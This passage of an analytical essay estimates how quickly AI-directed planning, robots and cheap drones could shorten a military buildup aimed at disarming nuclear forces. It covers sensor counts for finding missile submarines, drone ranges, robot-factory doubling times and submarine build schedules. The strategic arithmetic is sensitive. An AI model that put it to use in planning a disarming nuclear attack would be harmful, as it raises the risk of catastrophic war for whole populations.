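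Pit production may not limit a country that already has many warheads. The United States had 3,748 in its stockpile in September 2023, and if old pits age slowly, it can keep using them. A state with a few hundred warheads would need new fissile material before it could aim several at each silo.

### The case for many cheap systems

Some items are slow to produce because of their design. CSIS describes America's best missiles as built for performance rather than large-scale production. An AI could design weapons that use parts civilian factories already make, avoid materials with a single supplier, and are simple enough for ordinary workshops to assemble. Thousands of adequate weapons might then replace a few excellent ones, and the buildup would not have to wait for shipyards or casting pits.

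Recent programs support part of this argument. The American LUCAS attack drone, copied from an Iranian design, took 18 months to develop and costs $55,000. In May 2026, Anduril signed an agreement for a low-cost cruise missile and plans to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. By comparison, the first Tomahawk cruise missiles from a new order take 34 months to arrive. CSIS cautions that the Pentagon still has to test which of the cheap weapons work.

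Recent programs give mixed evidence on how quickly industry can deliver large undersea drones. The GAO reported in 2022 that the Navy's Orca, a submarine-sized vehicle, was at least three years late and 64 percent over its original cost estimate. The Navy had ordered the vehicles before their builder showed it was ready to make them, much as the Army ordered B-29s before the first one flew. Australia ordered dozens of Anduril's Ghost Sharks in 2025, after about three years of development, so developing a large undersea drone need not take a decade. Neither program shows that a country can make such vehicles by the thousand.

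Satellites are the best example of a complex product that became plentiful. The number of objects launched from the United States grew nearly tenfold between 2019 and 2025, or about 46% a year, without a war. The closest wartime counterpart is the Liberty ship, which was also built in large numbers to a standard design. But most of these satellites carry internet traffic. Satellites that watch the ground need different sensors, and adding more of them would not reveal a submarine deep underwater.

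Ukraine offers a test of how fast cheap weapons can grow in wartime. Denain and Rivière compared output before and after Russia's full-scale invasion for artillery shells and for FPV drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera:

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones, worldwide | 1.11x | 1.32x | 30 months |
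| Artillery shells, US and EU | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 16 months |

Drone production sped up less than that of any other product in Denain and Rivière's comparison, but that worldwide figure doesn't reflect the change inside Ukraine. Small workshops there, with no traditional factories, led an expansion to more than 2 million drones a year. This shows that a country can make a simple product in large numbers without waiting for new plants, though Ukraine could do so partly because civilian factories already mass-produced motors, cameras and batteries.

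Shells are a harder test for the argument because they are cheap and their design is old. Better design could not have saved much time, and at 1.7x a year, output still takes more than four years to grow tenfold. Even a cheap shell requires explosives, metal and machines to shape it.

### What the cheap systems would have to do

A disarming attack is also harder than what FPV drones do in Ukraine. LUCAS can fly about 500 miles, while Russia and China are large enough to keep launchers more than 1,000 miles from any coast. A drone with enough range would take hours to arrive, and a mobile launcher could leave in that time. A small drone carries too little explosive to destroy a silo built to survive a nearby nuclear blast.

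Batteries limit how far undersea drones can travel at speed, because the energy needed for each mile rises roughly with the square of speed. A drone that can travel 1,000 nautical miles in two weeks at 3 knots could travel only about 250 at 6 knots, in under two days. A nuclear-powered submarine can travel faster than 6 knots for months. Cheap drones would therefore do better waiting in place for submarines than chasing them.

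The number an attacker would need then depends on how far away each one can detect a submarine. Suppose a missile submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometers of ocean, an area about the size of the United States. If each sensor covers a circle with no overlap, the number needed is

N = A / (πr²)

where A is the area and r is the detection range.

| Detection range | Sensors needed |
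|---|---|
| 5 km | about 127,000 |
| 10 km | about 32,000 |
| 20 km | about 8,000 |

Doubling each sensor's detection range cuts the number of sensors needed by three quarters, so AI that picked out fainter sounds could save more industrial effort than a faster factory. In practice, the areas the sensors cover would have to overlap, which raises the number needed. If batteries lasted six months, a network of 32,000 sensors would need 64,000 new sensors every year. Factories could probably make that many simple devices, since the Pentagon hopes to field some 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. But an undersea sensor must also survive high pressure and report what it detects, and radio travels only a short way through seawater. Missile submarines could also stay close to home, where their own navy could hunt for the sensors.

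### Is production the main obstacle?

Many analysts think problems with detection and reliability would prevent a disarming attack before industrial limits did. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even with very capable AI, an attacker would struggle to be certain enough of success. Simple arithmetic supports them. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each of six submarines would destroy all six only 53 percent of the time. With twelve submarines, the chance of destroying them all is 28 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance against each, at least one of the twelve would survive in about one case in nine, and a single submarine can carry a dozen or more missiles.

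Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligent systems could locate even the quietest submarines and use vast numbers of tiny drones to disable nuclear forces. If he is right, how soon a country could carry out a disarming strike would depend largely on how fast factories could make the drones and sensors. But he does not show how the sensors would work, and many of the physical limits on detection, such as how sound fades in noisy water, would remain however good the software.

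Keir Lieber and Daryl Press take a position between these two. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors had already made silos and mobile launchers more vulnerable, without a large increase in production. In their view, a state with a large arsenal might need fewer new weapons than a simple count of targets suggests. Submarines would remain the most difficult targets.

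The two obstacles are also linked, because better detection reduces the number of sensors that factories must make, and more sensors can make up for poor detection. Defenders can also use AI to design quieter submarines or decoys that sound like submarines, and such a decoy may cost less than the weapon sent after it. Council on Foreign Relations analysts warn that failing to scale up any one step of production slows the whole process, and one step for this fleet is proving that it works. An attacker could practice against its own submarines but could not rehearse against the other side's whole force, and sea trials long enough to reveal how sensors fail would take months or years.

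## Could AI and robots speed up the physical work itself?

At Willow Run, making the tools and raising output took far longer than drawing the plans. AI that only gives instructions would shorten that work somewhat. Robots could shorten it more, since they can work all night and do jobs that employers cannot fill. If robots could also build factories and more robots, the supply of labor and machinery could keep growing even after a country ran out of workers. How much this would help a buildup depends on how fast the first robots could multiply. Two research groups have published estimates of that speed that look very different.

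### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, forecasts that AI will speed up physical production in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and the paper's tenfold estimate applies to this stage. That gain runs out because people can only work so efficiently, and the demand for more labor then pushes companies to develop better robots.

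The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Once robots can do every physical job, machines can make more machines without human help. A network of factories would do this together, rather than a single robot copying itself. Some would make parts for the machines that make parts for other machines. Many early robots might be human-shaped, because engineers designed most existing equipment for human bodies.

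In the last stage, which Davidson and Hadshar call nanotechnology, very small machines build things. Small things can multiply quickly, partly because they have more surface for their weight, which lets them take in materials faster. In good conditions, rats double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week in a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* Nobody has built machines that could do this, so a buildup in the next few years would probably depend on the two earlier stages.

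### Could robot factories double in a year?

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of factory robots took about six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's machinery and unlimited AI to run it, the stock of robots and the equipment that makes them could double in about a year.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could double their capital is to compare the value they add each year with the value of their buildings and machines. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines (the essay misprints both figures as billions). If they made only buildings and machines, they would need about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to produce as much capital as they already had.

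Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Factories often take more than a year to build, and wages make up about half the cost of producing capital goods, so the true doubling time should be longer. But Davidson and Hadshar think that robots running the plants day and night would more than make up for the wages. They also guess that AI management would make the process two to four times faster, which gives a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

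The other way is to ask how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American laborer earns about $40,000 a year. If a humanoid robot cost $100,000, could do any physical job, and worked three shifts a day at twice the average worker's productivity, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar calculation that gives six months, with the warning that growth would at first depend on how fast factories could build the robots.

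Davidson and Hadshar explain that five months is too short because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A company might spread that cost over ten years of output. If the number of robots doubled every year, each factory would have to pay for itself in one year, so the factory cost in each robot would be ten times higher. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the other.

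They call the essay a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its methods. Their conclusion about the doubling time also varies, from about a year in one place to "a few years" in another. Over a three-year buildup, output would grow eightfold with a one-year doubling time but only double with a three-year one.

Several assumptions make the estimate optimistic for a country that is arming. In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its two authors said the estimate assumes people reinvest everything the robots produce. Today's economy reinvests about a fifth of its output, and at that rate doubling would take five times as long. Missiles can't be used to make more machines, so a government that wants weapons soon would have to give up some growth, as happened with machine tools in 1940.

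Suppose a group of robot factories can spend a year either doubling its own capacity or producing one unit of weapons. If it makes weapons from the start, it has two units after two years and three after three. If it spends the first year doubling its capacity, it also has two units after two years, but four after three. Even with a one-year doubling time, then, using robots to build more robots first would not increase weapons output in a buildup that lasts less than two years.

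The cost of a robot also leaves out some of what robot factories depend on, such as power stations, mines and railways, which need much more capital per dollar of output than factories do. If a quarter of a new machine's value came from industries that need $8 of capital per dollar of yearly output, and the rest from industries that need $2.10, the average would be about $3.60. The starting figure, before any gain from AI, would then be 3.6 years instead of 2.1.

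Power could limit growth more directly. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* (on economic growth) estimates that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. If solar panels were the only source of electricity, the economy could not grow by more than 100 percent a year without using less electricity per dollar of output. Most growth forecasts are far below that limit, but an economy that doubled in a year would reach it, and factories would have to use all the panels' energy to make more panels. Factories could also burn gas or coal if there were enough turbines.

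New mines would take longer to open. A critic in the same online discussion cited averages of more than ten years to explore a deposit and show that it is worth mining, then 1.8 years for plans and permits and 2.6 for construction. The estimate counts the cost of raw materials, but that cost does not reflect how long buyers must wait for them. Early robots would need little metal, though. If each weighed 60 kilograms, 10 million would weigh 600,000 tons, and the world makes nearly 2 billion tons of steel a year. Mines would probably limit robot production only after several more doublings, except perhaps for a few special materials such as the metals in strong magnets.

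Robots should also become cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar think the rate of growth would double after the number of robots had doubled between one and five times. In the middle case, costs halve every three doublings, which is close to the 20 percent learning curve that many wartime factories followed. If the first three doublings took a year each, output would be 8 times higher after three years. The next three would take six months each, so output would be 64 times higher after four and a half years. Most of the growth would come late, and it would speed up this way only if the costs of factories and power stations fell as quickly as the cost of robots.

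### How many robots could factories make by 2030?

Denain and Rivière's report for Epoch AI starts from current production. They estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They do not trust that rate, because production is still small and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Four-legged robots, which companies use for inspection and security, are a better guide to growth. Factories made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output had been doubling every ten months.

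Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a new factory can open in 6 to 9 months in China if cost is no constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more common. In most Western countries a new factory takes more than two years, but converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

Labor would be a smaller problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Most of the jobs would not require advanced skills, so workers could train while the plants were being built.

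Most parts are plentiful too. Factories already make billions of cameras, sensors and bearings a year. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that reduces speed to increase force. A simple humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if robot makers could buy every one. Each humanoid also needs four cycloidal reducers, and the world makes 2 million of those a year, which gives the same limit. The real limit is lower because other industries need reducers as well, and robots with dexterous hands might need three times as many.

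Suppliers can expand, though. Reducers must be made to micrometer tolerances, which is far easier than making computer chips. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow by at least 4 times by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and by 10 to 30 times with one.

For their forecast, they suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. The table shows their ranges for the yearly production rate at the end of 2030 and the doubling times those ranges imply.

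| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | How likely they think it is | Growth in three years | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | 7.5 to 15x | 9 to 12 months |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively | 25 to 50x | 6 to 8 months |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | More than 75x | Under 6 months |

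For drones, which need fewer special factories, they think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year. If cheap drones can do the job, this figure matters more for a counterforce fleet than the humanoid figure does.

Denain and Rivière's forecast, like their wartime comparisons, leaves out AI that could direct the expansion better than any human. It also mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after factories have delivered many capable robots.

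### Why the estimates differ

Denain and Rivière's forecast implies doubling times of a year or less, even without better management or robots that build robots, though it looks more cautious than Davidson and Hadshar's. Robot makers can grow this fast because they start small and can draw on a much larger economy. Car companies can provide buildings, and existing suppliers can provide motors and batteries. American tank output grew even faster in the 1940s, partly for the same reason. Davidson and Hadshar's figure is for a whole industrial system that doubles using only what it makes itself, which is harder.

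For Davidson and Hadshar to be right, robots would have to do nearly every job in the supply chain, including repairs and building power stations. The robots' owners would have to reinvest most of the output in growth. Builders would have to open new plants much faster than they do now in most Western countries, since a factory that takes two years to build cannot help double output in one. None of these conditions holds today, though a determined government could bring about the reinvestment.

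Denain and Rivière's forecast is right only if reducer makers expand, robots become useful by about the end of 2027, and AI management and robot labor save little time before 2030. The last condition is plausible for robot labor because the forecast does not depend much on the number of workers, so replacing them with robots would change it little. Robots could still help by working night shifts on construction sites and in reducer plants. AI engineers might help more, by designing robots that need fewer reducers.

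Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a more basic condition for robots that build robots. The number of robots grows on its own only if robots build new ones faster than old ones wear out. If a robot lasts five years, it must build at least one fifth of a new robot each year to keep the number from falling. If it builds only a tenth, people have to build the rest. The condition is useful, but the paper's model leaves out supply chains, and its starting growth path comes from market forecasts of about a billion humanoids by 2050.

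One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects a much slower expansion, estimating that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. The participant compares the robots to Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but still need years to spread. Waymo has also had to win approval one city at a time, a delay that a government at war could remove for its own factories. At Denain and Rivière's higher rates, the world could pass 100 million robots in about six years if output kept doubling every year after 2030.

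### A live test in the data-center boom

The companies that build data centers for AI still cannot build as fast as they would like, even though they have more money than any wartime agency had and some of them own the most capable AI systems in the world. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. That is more than ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

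Shortages in the AI industry have moved around, as wartime shortages did in the 1940s. In 2023 buyers waited mostly for Nvidia's AI chips, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, could not package enough. By late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his biggest problem was finding powered buildings to plug the chips into. Memory chips ran short around the same time. Micron, one of the three main makers, said in December 2025 that it could supply only half to two thirds of what some of its key customers wanted. Micron had broken ground on a new plant in Idaho in 2022 and expected to make the first chips there in 2027.

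Electricity takes even longer. American power plants that opened in 2023 typically did so about five years after their owners first asked to join the grid, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, the local utility warned in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years for power. Some of this time goes into studying whether a new connection would overload nearby lines, which AI could do faster. But if it would, someone has to build new lines and transformers. Companies that instead generate their own power must compete for gas turbines, and by late 2025 the main makers had sold most of the turbines they could deliver over the next several years.

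Some of these suppliers could have expanded sooner, but earlier busts made them cautious. Memory makers lost billions of dollars when prices collapsed in 2023, and turbine makers built too much capacity around 2000. Wartime toolmakers hesitated for the same reason until the government promised to buy their output. A government could do the same today, but more capable AI would not remove the risk of another bust.

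The fastest documented build was Colossus, a computing cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI assembled in Memphis in 2024. According to xAI, it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running in 122 days, although suppliers had told Musk it would take 18 to 24 months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI training began 19 days after the first equipment racks arrived. xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days.

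xAI saved time mainly by avoiding things it would have had to wait for. It used an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a new building. The site's grid connection was far too small, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers and used large batteries to smooth swings in demand. It also rented portable cooling equipment, which Musk said took about a quarter of the country's supply. Crews worked around the clock. The chips, turbines and coolers already existed, so the 122 days do not include the time it took to make them.

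xAI also began running turbines without air permits, which angered nearby residents. The county granted a permit for 15 of them only in July 2025. A government that was rushing to arm might accept similar costs, as wartime shipyards accepted weaker welds.

Other builders could copy some of this, but they could not all do so at once. If one cluster took a quarter of the portable coolers, four clusters would use them all, and a fifth would have to wait for new ones. The builders of Oak Ridge's S-50 plant also saved time by using what already existed. AI could help a country find its empty buildings and idle generators, and the first few projects could then move very quickly.

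The boom is better evidence of how much money can speed up construction than of how much AI can. The AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were good at writing software but could not run a construction site, so better AI might do more. But the companies had strong reasons to use whatever help AI offered, and they still waited for the same kinds of things that delayed builders in the 1940s.

### Will the hardest tasks hold back the rest?

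Economists have a more general reason to expect slow gains. If a product needs many different tasks, output depends on the tasks that improve least. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. In simplified form, their model combines the output of each task like this:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite, because the other tasks limit it.

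Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply, gives σ in their model as 0.2. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each with an output of 1. Total output is then about 0.56. If robots could do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts, total output would rise only to 1, less than double. But if the people who did those nine tasks all moved to the tenth and raised its output tenfold, total output would reach 10, almost 18 times the original. The gain depends heavily on whether workers can move, and the wartime foundries showed how hard it can be to fill a single unpopular job.

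Jones and Tonetti used American data since 1950 to estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks, then ran the model forward. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects large gains to wait until machines can do the vast majority of weak-link tasks. The numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

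Critics think the model extrapolates from the past to a period that will be different. Bayesian Investor argues that weak links stop mattering in this way once robots can do them, and expects general-purpose robots around 2030, so the dispute is over when such robots will arrive. Energy might then replace labor as the weak link. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) adds that companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back, whereas in the model new ideas help every task. Coey also notes that the model leaves out digital workers, which could multiply much faster than people.

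Other economic models reach different results because they assume different things about the last tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually learn every task from data, and output grows without limit in a finite time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which machines also take over every task that growth needs, but argues that people would still have to check the work, which could hold back growth even if AI did 99 percent of everything else. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) also objects that some essential physical tasks may cost too much to automate, so people would go on doing them. None of these models can show which assumption is true.

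Weapons production probably has fewer weak links than the whole economy. Jones's examples of jobs that machines will be slow to take over include caring for a confused patient at night and running a kindergarten class, neither of which a submarine yard needs to build a hull. It does need people for jobs like another of his examples, rewiring an old building, which means working in cramped spaces that differ every time. It also needs inspectors who can vouch for a reactor weld. If robots took over the simpler jobs, the yard could retrain people for these harder ones, and output could grow until the yard ran out of workers who could do them.

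## How much shorter could an AI-run buildup be?

The length of a buildup depends on its critical path. If the steps on that path take t₁, t₂ and so on, the whole buildup takes

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Suppose AI makes each step faster by some factor s, called its speed-up. The buildup then takes

T(AI) = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

A speed-up of 2 halves a step, and a speed-up of 1 leaves it unchanged.

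The steps that AI cannot shorten set a minimum time for a buildup. If AI made design 100 times faster but did not speed up construction, a project with 10 months of design followed by 10 months of construction would shrink from 20 months to 10.1. Making the design 1,000 times faster would save only about three more days.

AI has already greatly sped up some small steps in submarine building. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) reports that AI software cut schedule planning at one submarine yard from 160 hours of work to under 10 minutes. But 160 hours is four weeks of work for one person, and a new attack submarine takes about eight years to build. Even if all other work had to stop during planning, speeding up one such plan would shorten construction by only about 1 percent. Better schedules might save more time by preventing delays,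 but the Navy did not report that any boat was finished sooner. The results also come from the Navy's own pilot projects, and the head of defense work at Palantir, which makes the software, told Breaking Defense (2025) that "we have to prove the value."

### A 36-month wartime chain

We can apply the formula to a simplified version of the American buildup, with four stages that add up to 36 months:

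| Stage | Length | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|
| Design and contracts | 6 months | Second half of 1940 |
| Plants and machine tools | 12 months | 1941 |
| Filling the supply line | 6 months | First half of 1942 |
| Ramp-up | 12 months | Mid-1942 to mid-1943 |

The dates roughly match the historical record. The defense program began in mid-1940, and TIME reported that manufacturers ordered tools late that year for plants that opened in 1941. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that munitions output had reached 86 percent of its peak by July 1943, about three years after the program began. Willow Run took a similar 37 months to reach peak production.

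In practice the stages overlapped, since some firms were already raising output while others were still building their factories. The least certain stage is the supply line, the time that metal, parts and finished weapons spend on their way from the mill to the armed forces. Its six-month figure comes from TIME's estimate of the gap between making a weapon and using it, which covers only part of that journey.

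If AI reduced the time for both design and ramp-up to zero, 18 months would remain. An AI that could not speed up construction or supply could therefore at most halve the length of this buildup.

### Planning only, or directing crews as well

An AI that only plans would handle the design, contracts, schedules and troubleshooting, and people would run the work. A more ambitious version would also direct crews as they worked. The speed-ups below are illustrations, not forecasts.

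| Stage | Without AI | Speed-up, planning only | Months | Speed-up, also directing crews | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and contracts | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Plants and machine tools | 12 | 1.25 | 9.6 | 2 | 6 |
| Filling the supply line | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Ramp-up | 12 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | | 22.6 | | 15 |

AI would make the buildup about 1.6 times as fast if it only planned, and 2.4 times as fast if it also directed crews.

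Some of these speed-ups are generous. Reducing design and contracts to one month assumes that governments and companies agree quickly, though in 1940 they argued for months about profits and taxes. The savings given earlier for wartime plants were also smaller, at 10 to 25 percent of the time needed for plants and tools and 25 to 50 percent of the ramp-up. If AI achieved those savings, cut the time for design and contracts by 50 to 80 percent, and saved no time in the supply line, the buildup would take about 22 to 29 months.

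Those ranges already assumed that AI directs human workers, so 15 months is well below what the wartime evidence supports. To reach it, crews would have to build and equip plants in half the time. That isn't impossible, since Denain and Rivière think Chinese firms can already open a factory in 6 to 9 months without AI. But those firms can do this partly because nearby suppliers of machines and materials have spare capacity, and better instructions would not create such suppliers in a country that lacks them.

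*The Industrial Explosion* expects AI-directed labor to raise output tenfold, but that gain does not by itself justify much larger speed-ups in a buildup. A crew that does three times as much work per hour still has to wait for a die that takes two months to cut, so it does not finish the job three times sooner.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one affects the total:

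| Change | Planning only | Also directing crews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 months | 15 months |
| Design and contracts speed up by 2, not 6 | 24.6 | 17 |
| Plants and tools do not speed up | 25 | 21 |
| Supply line does not speed up | 22.6 | 17 |
| Ramp-up does not speed up | 28.6 | 23 |
| Plants and tools take 24 months to begin with, not 12 | 32.2 | 21 |

If AI only plans, the result depends most on how long plants and tools take to build without it, and if AI also directs crews, on whether it can shorten the ramp-up. Design speed matters least. Even instant design would save only one more month in either case, because AI already removes most of the design time.

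Having suitable factories at the start would help more than most of these changes. The buildup would then skip the plant stage and take 24 months without AI, compared with 22.6 months when AI plans the building of new plants. A government that paid for spare factories a few years earlier could save about as much time as one with very good AI planners.

AI could also save time by overlapping stages. If suppliers filled the supply line while builders were still finishing the plant, the planning-only total would fall from 22.6 months to 16.6. Suppliers would need a finished design and spare capacity, and they would risk having to scrap parts if the design changed. AI could reduce that risk by catching conflicts between parts early.

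The formula also assumes that each project can get what it needs. If many firms used AI at once, a backlog like the toolmakers' in 1941 would lengthen the plant stage.

### When robots arrive too late

Robots would help with the steps where AI-directed people are slowest. If a country already had plenty of capable robots, and they raised the speed-ups for plants, the supply line and ramp-up to 3, 2 and 4, the buildup would take 1 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 11 months, instead of 15 with AI-directed crews alone.

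A country without robots would have to build them first. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. If a converted plant then needed a few more months to make enough robots, they would arrive about a year after the decision to build them.

| When capable robots become available | Total length of the buildup |
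|---|---|
| Already available at the start | 11 months |
| After 6 months, while crews work | 12.7 months |
| After 12 months, while crews work | 14.3 months |
| After 12 months, with nothing started until then | 23 months |

Robots that arrive after a year save less than a month, because AI-directed crews have finished the plants and most of the other work by then. Waiting for robots before starting would make the buildup take eight months longer than doing it without them. Making robots could also take builders and machine tools away from the weapons plants, which would shrink or reverse the small gain.

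Robots would therefore matter most to a country that had already bought them for ordinary business. Its rivals would see robots filling warehouses and car plants, which looks nothing like a military buildup, and the country could move many of the robots to weapons plants once it decided to arm. Current robots cannot do most of this work. The 11-month figure assumes that future robots can, and that there are enough of them.

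### A submarine and a small drone

A fleet is ready only when it has every item it cannot do without, so the slowest of these items sets the date:

T(fleet) = max(T(submarines), T(drones), T(interceptors), …)

In July 2026 the Navy ordered nine attack submarines and five larger ballistic missile submarines for $76.6 billion, as Ceder (2026) reported in *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*. *США не получат новейшие подлодки Virginia раньше 2035 года*, an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, cites Navy budget documents with preliminary estimates of 94 to 102 months to build each attack submarine. According to the article, yards would start the first in September 2026 and deliver the last in July 2038, almost 12 years later. Some of the work begins before the official start. The Navy had already signed contracts worth over $2 billion that spring,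 partly for equipment that takes a long time to make, according to *США начнут получать новейшие подлодки Virginia Block VI не ранее 2035 года* from TsAMTO, a Russian center that studies the arms trade.

Suppose a submarine takes 98 months, the middle of that range. A rough guess is that 8 of those months go to planning and orders, 50 to making parts and hull sections, 30 to joining and fitting out, and 10 to testing. If AI only did the planning, and planning went 6 times as fast and everything else 1.25 times as fast, the boat would take about 73 months. That is roughly the pace of American yards in the 2000s, which took 5 to 6 years per boat. If AI also directed crews, and parts and assembly went twice as fast and testing 1.5 times as fast, the boat would take 48 months.

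Robots could help more with submarines because they would arrive early in construction. If they arrived after 12 months and raised the speed-ups to threefold for parts and assembly and twofold for testing, the boat would take about 37 months instead of 48, assuming they could do the cramped work inside a hull.

The first of the Navy's new missile submarines is a useful test of how much ordinary measures can speed up production. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who oversees submarine programs, calculated that at the pace of early 2026 the remaining work would take about four years. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow 2026) reports that by November the yard was doing nearly 2.5 times as much work per week on the boat. It had moved to round-the-clock shifts, raised pay, improved its facilities and worked more closely with suppliers. At the faster pace, four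 years of work would take about 19 months, and the Navy again expects to receive the boat in 2028.

A speed-up of 2.5 is therefore possible on one boat, even without robots, but would be harder to achieve on all of them. Across the industry, the hours spent building submarines rose about 30 percent in a year, from 22 million to nearly 29 million (Gossrow 2026, *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*). The yard may have gained part of its speed on the lead boat by moving people and parts from other boats. Its round-the-clock shifts also use some of the spare capacity that AI might otherwise have found.

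A buildup of small uncrewed vehicles would be much quicker. Suppose it takes 6 months to adapt an existing design, 3 to equip a workshop, 3 to fill the supply line and 6 to ramp up production, or 18 in all. With the same speed-ups as in the wartime chain, the buildup would take 9.4 months if AI only planned and 6.5 if it also directed crews.

| Item | Without AI | Planning only | Also directing crews |
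|---|---|---|---|
| Small uncrewed vehicle | 18 months | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Typical wartime weapon | 36 months | 22.6 | 15 |
| Attack submarine | 98 months | 73 | 48 |

If the fleet needs new submarines, it cannot be ready before month 48, even if the drones take 3 months to make instead of 6.5. If AI halved the whole schedule in the budget documents, the last of nine submarines would still take nearly 6 years to arrive. The budget schedule is already ambitious, with a boat arriving every 4 to 5 months, more than twice the current rate. Much of the speed-up from AI might be needed just to keep the yards on time.

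An attacker would have good reason to plan on getting more use out of its existing submarines rather than depend on new ones. Of the ten submarines that entered or returned to American service in the year to November 2026, two were new and eight came out of maintenance or post-delivery work. According to Gossrow, total maintenance delays fell from 1,400 days in 2024 to about 500 in 2026, helped by a stock of spare parts that the Navy built up over three years. The fleet's completion date would then depend on the next slowest item, perhaps interceptors, which now take about three years from order to first delivery.

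The formula measures the time until a factory reaches its planned rate, but the attacker would also need time to build up enough drones or sensors. A plant that makes 2,000 undersea sensors a month would need another 16 months to make 32,000. Four such plants would need only 4 months, but the country would have to build and supply all of them at once. If a new undersea drone also needed six months of sea trials to show that its batteries and sensors last, AI-directed crews would need 12.5 months to get it to full production rather than 6.5.

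### Was the 1940s buildup an easy case?

The 36-month baseline comes from a country that started with many idle workers and factories. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output grew faster when unemployment was higher, because firms could hire without taking workers from other war work. They quote a historian who describes a powder plant in Indiana that drew so many job seekers that the nearby town grew from 800 people to 15,000. Unemployment is now far lower than in 1940, and nobody can quickly convert a car plant to make submarines.

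Public support is harder to compare. The United States had public support after Pearl Harbor, but the first half of the 36 months was mostly peacetime, and output grew far more slowly then. A state that built a counterforce fleet in peacetime would have no attack to rally the public, and might face opposition from voters who saw the fleet as dangerous. An authoritarian government could ignore some of this opposition, but it would still have to persuade or force workers to move where they were needed.

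The wartime baseline also looks slow because officials planned without the software that companies use today and many war plants were new to the work. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 war industries were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. Closing that gap would have raised output by about a third with the same workers and machines. In an AI-run buildup, factories that had just switched to a new weapon might have a similar gap, but a missile plant that had been running for years probably would not.

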